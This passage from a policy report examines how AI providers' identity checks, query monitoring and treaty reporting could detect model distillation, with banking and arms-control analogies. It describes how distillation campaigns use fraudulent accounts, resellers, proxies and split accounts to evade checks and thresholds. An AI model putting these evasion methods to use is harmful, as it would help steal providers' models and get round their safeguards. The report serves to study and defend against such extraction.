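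The main American proposal for cloud customers is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. It covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". An ordinary model API seems to fall outside this definition, because someone who sends prompts to Claude or GPT doesn't run their own software on the provider's computers. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* suggests that the rule could still bring identity checks to model APIs, but the rule's wording gives little support for this, and VOVE ID sells such checks. The proposal does cover network proxy services, which distillers can use to hide their location.

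### American rules in December 2026

No American rule in force appears to require AI providers to verify their API customers in general. The table lists the closest measures.

| Measure | Whose identity or access it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | In force, but depends on further rules |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | The same customers, and those of resellers | No sign of a final version |
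| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Some cloud customers, through guidance on warning signs | Not enforced |
| Chip export rule, January 2026 | Remote users of American chips sold to China | Issued |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign users of two Claude models | Partly relaxed within two weeks; challenged in court |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillers and sellers of fraudulent accounts | Approved in committee; not law |
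| Remote Access Security Act | Remote users of export-controlled technology | Pending in June 2026 |

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. In a letter to Congress, the White House (2021) presented the order as a response to foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Hackers could rent a server, attack someone and move to another server before investigators reached them.

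Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud company would have to record every customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, but not what the customer planned to use the service for. It would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who control a company or own at least 25 per cent of it. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, much longer than some providers keep the text of queries. It would not have to verify customers it believed to be American, so a distiller might avoid the check by using an American shell company and hiding its foreign owners.

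The proposal also drew on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which called for reports whenever a foreign customer used an American cloud to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The earlier estimate for a distilled equivalent of gpt-oss-120B was 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 1/200 of that threshold, so training one would probably not have triggered a report.

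Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and for the duties on foreign resellers. Ordinary customer checks still have a basis in Order 13984. That order relies on a national emergency, which the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extends for another year.

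Other rules focus on chips. The *AI Diffusion Rule* added a warning sign about cloud services to the Bureau of Industry and Security's know-your-customer guidance. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) argues that it remains legally in effect. Another rule from January 2025 introduced a customer vetting form for the chip industry, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires Chinese buyers of certain American chips to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The buyer must therefore enforce an American restriction against users who may be in its own country.

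The US government came closest to controlling API access on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a break with three earlier opinions in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. By September, Anthropic was describing Fable as generally available. The concern behind the order was reportedly hacking, not distillation, but the episode shows how hard it is to apply a nationality rule when a provider has not already verified its customers' nationality.

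The main distillation bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would, as introduced, let the government sanction foreign companies that distil closed American models without permission, and foreign businesses that knowingly sell access to those models to barred customers. The bill does not require providers to check customers' identities, but evading a provider's identity checks is one of the things that can make distillation an attack under the bill. A distiller who evaded a provider's voluntary check could therefore face sanctions.

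The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously in April, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), which wants the bill changed to protect legitimate research. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A second, bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the US standards institute, develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Such guidance might encourage identity checks but would not normally require them.

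### What providers and other governments require

Providers have introduced some checks themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require organisations to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation submits a government identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. These rules make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but the document identifies a person and does not show who owns the organisation.

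In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not sell Claude. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it also excludes a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore. Such a rule catches customers who are honest about their owners, but Alibaba's alleged campaign months later used fraudulent accounts, which would have hidden the ownership.

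Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudulent accounts most often exploited. By September, it could also require proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of resale or of use from China, Russia or Iran, and it banned those that failed. Because only suspicious accounts are checked, most customers are not inconvenienced, but a careful distillation campaign can also escape the check if its accounts avoid being flagged by monitoring.

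The strictest approach is to admit only approved customers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. Vetting may have deterred distillers, but a model with few users also has few accounts to steal or rent. A provider that sold its main product this way would lose most of its customers.

China's 2023 rules on synthetic content require services offered in China that generate text, images or video to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card. The rules are meant to control online content, but they show that identity checks on a very large number of AI users are feasible. The European Union's AI Act has no general requirement to identify API customers, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced models mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one possible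 safety measure.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks look for beneficial owners because criminals can hide behind shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business. The 25 per cent test alone is easy to avoid. If five partners each own a fifth of a company, none of them meets it, and the bank has to work out who controls the company. The Commerce Department's definition is also too narrow for a treaty because it counts only individuals. A laboratory owned entirely by a ministry has no individual owner, so the record might name its director and leave out the state. A treaty would need to count public bodies as owners.

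Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily people could obtain anonymous companies in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the international rules more often than firms in wealthy countries. A provider that accepted a company's registration papers as proof of ownership would be relying on these same weak checks.

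Studies disagree about how well government rules for identifying company owners work. In 2016 the US Treasury began to require title insurers in some areas to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Hundtofte and Rantala found that such purchases fell by about 70 per cent. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi later found little effect and pointed to weak checking and enforcement.

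Pol (2020) estimated that money-laundering rules as a whole recover less than 0.1 per cent of criminal funds, and that businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than the authorities recover. The total amount of criminal money is largely guesswork, and the comparison leaves out crimes that the rules deterred. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to judge identity rules by how many forms businesses complete.

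Identity checks might work better against distillation than against money laundering in one respect, because an AI provider can often read what the customer is doing, whereas a bank sees mostly amounts and names. Large campaigns also need many accounts. Under the earlier assumptions about length and price, the output that Alibaba collected, according to Anthropic's June letter, would cost $3.6 million. If each of the almost 25,000 accounts needed a $50 false identity, that would add about $1.25 million.

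A patient state would pay much less, because it could register 20 real companies for perhaps $2,000 each, or $40,000 in total, and give each one a plausible business. Some companies that commented on the Commerce Department's plans similarly objected that capable attackers would know how to avoid identity checks. The checks would still leave a record of directors, addresses and payments, which might help investigators if one of the state's companies made a mistake.

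### Stolen accounts and resellers

An identity check at signup does not help if someone later steals the account, because the records then name the victim. Compulsory checks would probably make verified accounts more valuable to thieves. Providers could limit the damage by accepting an API key only from the customer's usual networks and by repeating the identity check when the customer's usage changes sharply.

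Resellers are a larger problem because the provider checks only the reseller's own account. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to verify their customers to the same standard as American cloud companies. An American company that found a reseller was not doing so would have had 30 days to end the relationship. The Commerce Department assumed that foreign resellers would comply and admitted it could not estimate how many there were.

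Such a duty could close much of the gap for authorised resellers. Cloud platforms and aggregators have contracts with AI providers and usually know who is paying them. A reseller could attach a fixed code to each customer's queries and disclose the customer's name only if an investigation justified it. The provider could then tell whether 100,000 queries came from one customer or from a thousand. If all resellers used the same code for the same company, providers could also recognise a customer that split its work between resellers.

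The duty would do little about China's transfer stations, because an operator that deceives the provider about its own identity will not report its customers honestly. Only the government of the country where the operator is based could enforce the duty directly. China may be able to enforce it more easily than most countries, since many customers pay through WeChat or Alipay, which hold verified identities. But under a treaty, the state that controlled those records might also be the one under suspicion.

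Banks face a comparable problem when they process payments for other banks, whose customers they have never met. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that allowed traffickers to launder at least $881 million in drug money through its American bank, which had placed Mexico in its lowest risk category. Much of the money came through HSBC's Mexican affiliate. If a sister company's checks can be unreliable, a provider should not rely on a reseller's assurances alone. A reseller that secretly belongs to a distiller, as Anthropic alleges of MiniMax's shell company, would be vouching for its own parent. An honest list of customers would still not show whether the reseller had sold those customers' conversations to someone else.

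### Privacy, cost and usage thresholds

Identity checks would create large collections of sensitive documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked a contractor and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A record linking dissidents' or journalists' names to their questions could endanger them even if it were never stolen. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2022 that giving the general public access to company ownership registers interfered too much with privacy. Its reasoning does not rule out narrower access by investigators, which is all a distillation inquiry would need.

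The Commerce Department estimated that verifying one new cloud customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Checking a million API accounts at that price would cost $39 million, which a leading AI company could afford but a small competitor might not. Customers who lack the right documents or live in countries where verification is difficult could lose access. Banks have sometimes dropped whole groups of customers because checking them cost more than they brought in. AI providers could do the same to small firms and universities in poorer countries.

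Providers could reduce all three problems by checking only customers whose usage exceeds a threshold. If the threshold exempted 95 per cent of a million accounts, the cost would fall to less than $2 million and most people would never have to show a document. But distillers could stay below the threshold by splitting their queries among several accounts. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long tried to avoid these reports by making several smaller deposits. The law forbids this and requires banks to combine transactions that they know are by or for the same person.

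If a provider required identification only from customers who exceeded 1,000 exchanges a month, Alibaba's alleged campaign, which averaged about 50 million a month, would need about 50,000 accounts to stay below the threshold. That is many times the 3,500 that Anthropic counted at the campaign's peak. A state that wanted a million exchanges over a year would need only 84 accounts. The provider could apply the threshold to the combined total of accounts that appeared to be related, but it would first need query monitoring to find the connections. Lowering the threshold to 100 would raise the smaller campaign's requirement to about 830 accounts, but it would also require identification from anyone who asks a model more than about three questions a day.

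## Turning company findings into treaty reports

A provider that suspects distillation can close the accounts the same day without having to explain why. When Anthropic published its findings in February, it decided what to count, whom to name and when, and the accused companies had no formal way to reply. For a finding like this to be used under a treaty, the provider would have to follow a fixed rule about when to report, someone else would have to check the report, and the accused state would need a chance to answer.

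### What published proposals offer

None of the main AI treaty proposals contains this kind of reporting channel. In Koopmanschap and Barten's tables of eight proposals, the closest measures are identity checks on customers who rent computing power, limits on cloud access for countries outside the agreement, and financial intelligence.

Four of the eight are general studies of verification. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods meant to give early and reliable warning of violations. Financial intelligence is the most relevant to distillation, because someone has to pay for the queries. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, both that study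 and a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin School include interviews and whistleblower protections. An insider could reveal that a model was distilled from a foreign one, which chip inspections would miss.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, AI companies would not have to report on their customers, but developers would have to hand over all their training data before any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could search that data for a foreign model's answers. This would work only for runs that a state declares, and plain imitation can use far less compute than the threshold. The notes to the draft also suggest that the parties could bar countries outside the agreement from using AI models through APIs, but this would not stop a country that joined from distilling them.

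Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes closest to a rule on distillation. It counts all of the teacher's training computation towards the student's total and caps that total at 10²⁷ FLOP. A student of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP teacher in the earlier example would be well within the cap, but above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which companies operating in the United States would have to register a training run. Regulators could apply the rule only if they knew that the student had a teacher, which they could learn from a provider's report.

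Provider reports should not be left out just because they would catch only some campaigns. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that mechanisms that are incomplete on their own can still work well together.

### From a threshold to an answer

A treaty might require a report when linked accounts receive more than a billion tokens of output in 90 days and the provider also sees some sign that the customer is collecting training data. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, that is 200,000 exchanges. The 400,000 that Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi would exceed the threshold, while the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek in February would not. The software firm that generated two million customer-support dialogues from a template could also exceed it, so a report should start an inquiry and not be treated as an accusation.

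Banks already report suspicious customers in a similar way. American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after noticing it. The law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them from telling the customer. AI providers would need similar protection, and a period of secrecy would give them time to preserve records before the operator learned of the investigation.

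Banks also show how a reporting system can fill up with useless reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because regulators punish a missing report more readily than an unnecessary one. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the typical large bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 per cent of its reports. Since most automated alarms at an AI provider would probably flag innocent customers, an investigator should review each case before the provider files a report.

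The report would then go to a national authority. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies send production figures to their own government, which declares them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For distillation, the authority could check the provider's calculations, combine reports from several providers and remove customers' details. But it could also suppress a report about an ally or a domestic company.

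The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reduces this risk by having monitoring stations send signed data to a shared centre in Vienna, which passes it to all member states. The centre analyses the data but leaves it to the states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. In August 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting after a deadly explosion at a Russian military test site, and the treaty organisation could see the gap. Providers could not share raw queries this widely, because the queries contain customers' secrets. But when a provider files a report with its government, it could also send the international body a dated hash of the report. The hash would not reveal the report's contents, but the body would know if the government never forwarded the report.

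The international body could also compare providers' figures with what states declare. Under the chemical convention, both the exporting and the importing state declare certain shipments. Their figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of counting, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask questions. For distillation, the direction of the mismatch would matter. If a state declares that its developers trained on 40 billion tokens from foreign models, and providers recorded sending those developers 55 billion, the extra 15 billion may not have been used for training. If providers recorded only 25 billion, the developers must have obtained at least 15 billion elsewhere, perhaps from resellers. A state hiding a whole campaign would not declare it, so the body would have to rely on providers' reports.

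Finally, the accused state would answer. Scher and colleagues' draft gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify, compared with up to ten days under the chemical convention. Five days might be enough to identify the company involved, but probably not to examine its training data. A treaty could set deadlines of five days for a first reply and 60 days for a full one.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the draft lets the accuser request an inspection at short notice. Every member of an executive council must agree to the inspection. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own companies. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. However, no state requested such an inspection in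 the convention's first 25 years, so an easier procedure does not guarantee that states will use it.

### What a report should contain

A report needs enough detail for another expert to check its reasoning, but most customer data can stay with the provider. The table shows one possible format.

| Subject | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | First and last activity, date of discovery | Complete logs |
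| Origin of the case | Whether the first lead came from the provider, another company or a government | Identities of confidential informants |
| Volume | Exchanges, accounts, and tokens sent and received, with the counting method and margin of error | Prices and total sales |
| Teacher | Models queried and skills targeted | Model size and training methods |
| Links between accounts | Types of evidence and how many accounts each one connects | Card numbers and identity documents |
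| Signs of training | Description of templates or extraction attempts, with a few redacted samples | Full conversations and details of classifiers |
| Operator | Suspected organisation, level of confidence, and innocent explanations considered | Names of unrelated customers |
| Permission | Whether the provider had authorised distillation | Other contract terms |
| Records | Hash of the preserved evidence and how long the provider will keep it | The evidence itself, unless an inspector asks for it |

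Token counts are the most important addition to what providers now publish, because the earlier estimates for Alibaba's alleged campaign varied threefold with the assumed length of an exchange. A report should also record whether the distillation was authorised. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, notes that developers sometimes authorise distillation, for example to adapt a model for the life sciences. The form should describe what happened without calling it theft, a label that the Institute for Law & AI says people often take for granted when discussing distillation.

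The origin of the case matters because governments and companies share information with each other. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that the White House planned to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American AI companies. If an intelligence agency tells a provider which accounts to examine, the provider's report does not independently confirm what the agency believes.

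Reports should also be short because the accused state may read them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the treaty's technical body passes all the information it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. A report about a suspected Chinese campaign would therefore reach Beijing, including anything that reveals how the provider detected the campaign. A treaty with provider reports would need either an exception to that rule or a report format that is safe for the accused state to read.

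### Why the accused would distrust the provider

The main objection to provider reports is that the provider has conflicts of interest. It competes with the companies it would report, sells to the customers it would police, and must obey a government that is a party to the treaty.

These interests can bias a provider's findings in different ways. A provider has reason to exaggerate what a foreign competitor has taken, because the two are rivals, and to overlook a large customer, because it wants the revenue, especially if that customer breaks no other rule. The provider's government could press it to search some customers more thoroughly than others, withhold a finding, or release one during a negotiation. The NSA, CISA and FBI have already accused six Chinese companies, so any American treaty report China received would come from a government that had already taken sides.

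American critics, too, suspect that the companies are using safety as a cover for commercial advantage. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption for safety talks "a ruse". Officials in Beijing are unlikely to be more trusting.

Older treaties could partly avoid this problem by relying on physical evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can independently check the measurements used in nuclear verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. A provider's logs are harder to trust because the provider creates them and could change them.

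### Checking the monitor

Outside auditors could reduce this distrust. Each day, the provider could send the international body a hash of that day's logs. An auditor who later computed a different hash from the logs would know that someone had altered them. This method can only detect changes made after the provider computes the hash. A dishonest provider could still leave exchanges out beforehand, or invent a campaign by sending queries from accounts it secretly controls.

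Independent equipment could help find exchanges missing from a provider's logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures the network traffic of a group of AI chips in a record that both sides can later trust. An auditor could compare the gateway's totals with the logs. However, the device is still a schematic design intended for checking how chips are used, and its record would not by itself show who was behind a query.

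A better check for bias would be for the treaty body to plant pairs of test campaigns that are identical except for who appears to be behind them. If a provider reported 18 of 20 that seemed to come from a Chinese rival but only 9 of 20 that seemed to come from an American startup, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tries. The body could also plant innocent benchmark teams to see whether the provider reported them as distillers.

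The OPCW runs similar tests on laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons. It regularly sends them prepared samples, and only laboratories that keep scoring well can analyse real ones. Those laboratories know they are being tested, but AI providers should agree to the tests in general without knowing when they will happen. Once a provider reported a planted campaign, the testers would have to reveal quickly and confidentially that it was a test, or it could cause a real diplomatic dispute.

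Common thresholds would limit a provider's discretion. Without them, a company could report a competitor after 200,000 exchanges and a valued customer only after two million. But distillers could stay below a published threshold. If it were 200,000, a campaign could collect 150,000 exchanges from each of five providers, 750,000 in total, without triggering a report. To help detect such campaigns, providers could submit basic details of smaller cases, perhaps from a tenth of the threshold, so that cases from different providers could be matched.

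States could agree on such standards before they had a treaty. Ansari discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review how well each member applies them. This model could help governments compare how they supervise AI providers, but it would not establish whether a particular report was true.

The system would be fairer if Chinese providers had the same reporting duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also sell access to their models and could report suspicious foreign customers to their own government. Each government would then hold data on the other country's companies, which would give both a reason to keep reports narrow. The duty to report would have to depend on query volume and evidence of training rather than breach of contract, because DeepSeek's terms allow distillation and it would rarely have a breach to report. The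 burden would still be uneven. As long as American models are stronger, most distillers will want to query them, and most reports will concern Chinese developers. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so their developers would often have no queries to report.

Planted campaigns and audits together could expose a provider that altered its logs or treated rivals more harshly. No technical check can stop a government from privately pressuring a company. Filing reports directly with the international body would make existing reports harder to hide, but a provider under pressure could still decide not to write one.

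### When monitoring looks like espionage

Queries can reveal sensitive information as well as distillation. According to Anthropic, the surveillance footage in Moonshot's alleged relay came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. An engineer at a large state-owned company also exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese firms. Some of the requests that DeepSeek allegedly relayed involved work on a police system for comparing people's movements with police records, and others contained the specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme.

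Writing about biological research, Anthropic says that providers can see activity that even governments cannot, and that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value. Anthropic also shares some findings with the authorities, so a Chinese official could reasonably call this intelligence collection, even though Anthropic says Chinese companies sent the data to Claude themselves.

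A treaty that relied on AI providers could be discredited if one state learned that another had used distillation reports to find military secrets. A similar discovery damaged United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. The United States used the inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and press reports about this in January 1999 helped discredit the inspection body. The UN replaced it later that year.

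Arms control agreements allow some spying. Scher and colleagues' draft lets each party use its own satellites, signals intelligence and cyber capabilities to verify compliance, and forbids the others from interfering. Provider monitoring is harder to accept because it also covers hospitals, companies and private citizens whose conversations have nothing to do with the treaty. American providers already hold much of this data, but a reporting duty could require them to keep it longer and give officials a routine reason to ask for it.

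Narrow reports would reduce the problem. The treaty could also forbid governments from using the information for anything else, and require providers to delete unrelated secrets once an investigation ends. But the monitored state couldn't reliably check whether an American company had given the same data to an intelligence agency. Its best protection would be to keep sensitive work off foreign models and stop its own companies from secretly relaying it to them. This gives states a security reason to act against relays, whether or not they care about distillation.

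### Comparing records between providers

A campaign spread over several companies may become visible only when they compare what they have seen. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators make such comparisons. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories: vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It does not name distillation, but information about who is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model could fall under threats.

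In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information that could help detect distillation. The cooperation seems to have been limited. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to Congress in June (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), he said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The Forum also lacks some important companies, such as SpaceXAI, whose Grok models are among those that the American agencies list as distilled by Chinese companies.

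Providers could find connections without exchanging customer lists. CNAS suggests sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Simple hashing protects some of these poorly. For example, there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so one modern graphics chip can hash them all in under a minute and find which one produced a given hash. Hashed prompts are hard to match because changing a single word produces a completely different hash. Providers would have to hash only the fixed part of a template, or compare embeddings.

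A method called private set intersection protects phone and card numbers better. Each provider converts an identifier into a number h and raises it to a secret power, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. The other provider then raises the result to its own secret power. The order makes no difference, because

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

If the prime is 23, h is 2 and the secret powers are 3 and 5, applying the powers in either order gives 16. Real systems use far larger numbers, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h. If both providers have the same card on file, they get the same result and know they have a match, while the rest of their lists stay hidden.

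A dishonest provider could still add guesses to its list to find out whether a rival serves a particular customer. A neutral body could limit how many identifiers each company submits and check that they come from real investigations. Matches would also need interpretation, since unrelated people can share a network address and several companies may run the same public benchmark.

American antitrust law is another obstacle, because cooperation on security can look like rivals agreeing not to compete. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together will draw scrutiny from regulators at home and abroad. In late 2024, the US government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which added to the uncertainty. But the obstacle may be smaller than companies fear. Miller argues in *4 Paths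 To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves considerable room for joint safety work.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill in July 2026 that would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks. It follows a 2015 law that did the same for cybersecurity. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. They would also need internal controls on using what they learned for other purposes. Just Security's account, written by people whose organisation advised the sponsors, is favourable to the bill.

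According to Just Security, the bill protects information sharing about distillation only when it concerns theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. Two American providers that compared evidence about a campaign from an allied country, or from an American developer, might have no protection. A treaty would need a rule that applied to every party. It could also avoid much of the antitrust problem by having providers send their records to a national authority for matching, so that competitors never exchange customer information directly.

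## Teacher models that escape monitoring

Provider reports can cover only models that a company runs on its own systems in a country bound by the treaty. A distiller can also learn from models outside that group, some of which are nearly as strong. Monitoring therefore protects more when the monitored models are further ahead of the best unmonitored one.

### Teachers without a provider to watch them

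| Teacher | Why a treaty's providers would miss the queries | What a treaty could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run privately | The user runs it on its own chips | Limit future releases and inspect large groups of chips |
| Model sold by a provider outside the treaty | The provider has no duty to monitor or report | Offer chips, cloud services or market access in return for monitoring |
| Closed model installed on a customer's machines | The queries never leave the customer's building | Require sealed logs or restrict such sales |
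| A state's own models | The state controls both the model and its logs | Require the state to declare its models and training data |
| Exchanges already collected | Nobody sends new queries | Require a declaration, with little hope of checking it |

Open-weight models are the hardest of these to control because nobody can recall them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers one of the strongest for download, with commands for running it locally. The licence for its predecessor, Kimi K3, puts no conditions on internal use, according to TechInformed, so a state laboratory that kept its student model to itself would probably not breach the terms. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open-weight models above 10 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that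 the hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports, and their use as teachers is just as hard to reverse.

If a state runs the teacher model itself, a treaty's chip inspections could help more than monitoring by providers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows only the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than the 1,280 that 16 H100s hold. A state could get around this limit by using chips with more memory or a smaller teacher. It could also run the model in a declared facility and tell inspectors that civil servants were using it for office work, which would look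 much the same as distillation from outside.

Some customers, such as armed forces and banks, want a closed model installed in their own data centre. Google sells Gemini this way, on systems with no internet connection. A treaty could require a sealed device beside the model to count tokens for an inspector, but few defence ministries would accept one. It would be easier to require providers to declare these installations and to ban such installations for laboratories under a compute cap.

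The United States already has the strongest teacher models on its territory, so an American state programme would have no reason to query foreign ones. Monitoring would constrain it only if American providers reported on their own government's laboratories. Other parties could reasonably see provider monitoring as a rule that restricts them but not the United States. The draft treaty's requirement to hand over training data before large runs would apply more evenly.

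Query monitoring cannot detect the use of exchanges that distillers have already collected or bought from resellers. The 755 billion tokens estimated earlier for Alibaba's alleged campaign would be about 3 terabytes of plain text, which fits on a single hard drive. Such an archive normally loses value as newer teachers surpass the model that generated it. If a treaty stopped frontier models from improving, however, the archive's quality would stay close to that of the best available teacher's output.

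### The gap that monitoring protects

Let M be the capability of the best monitored teacher and U that of the best teacher a state can use without being monitored. Even a monitor that caught every campaign could protect at most

max(0, M − U).

If the two are equal, monitoring protects nothing. A state's own strongest model counts towards U, as does any open-weight model it can run.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rough measure of this gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. SCSP reported a five-point gap between Claude Fable 5, at 163, and Kimi K3, at 158. Epoch AI's data from 1 September gives their scores as 162.5 and 157.3. With Fable 5 as the best monitored teacher and K3 as the best unmonitored one, monitoring protects a gap of at most 5.2 points. If a provider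 outside the treaty offered a model at 160, the protected gap would fall to 2.5 points.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5.2 points is about four and a half months of progress. Release dates give a similar gap. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to beat K3's score, came out 4.4 months before K3, and GPT-5.3 Codex, the record holder just below that score, came out 5.3 months before. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that such figures differ because progress comes in jumps as companies release models, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines. Epoch's trend line for the frontier passed K3's score around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3's launch.

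The choice of method sometimes matters more than this. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months.

Users can notice a five-point difference. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. But the scores are uncertain, and the 90 per cent ranges for Fable 5 and K3 overlap slightly. Epoch also cautions that developers of open-weight models may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, in which case the true gap is larger.

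Epoch's September data predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October and describes as a further-trained version of K3. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 at launch on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. On that measure, monitoring GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon would have protected nothing once Moonshot's weights were available.

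The lead may not have lasted. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models could explain the change, or Artificial Analysis may have revised its scale. Either way, a treaty body would have to recalculate the gap every few weeks.

### Skills that a general score leaves out

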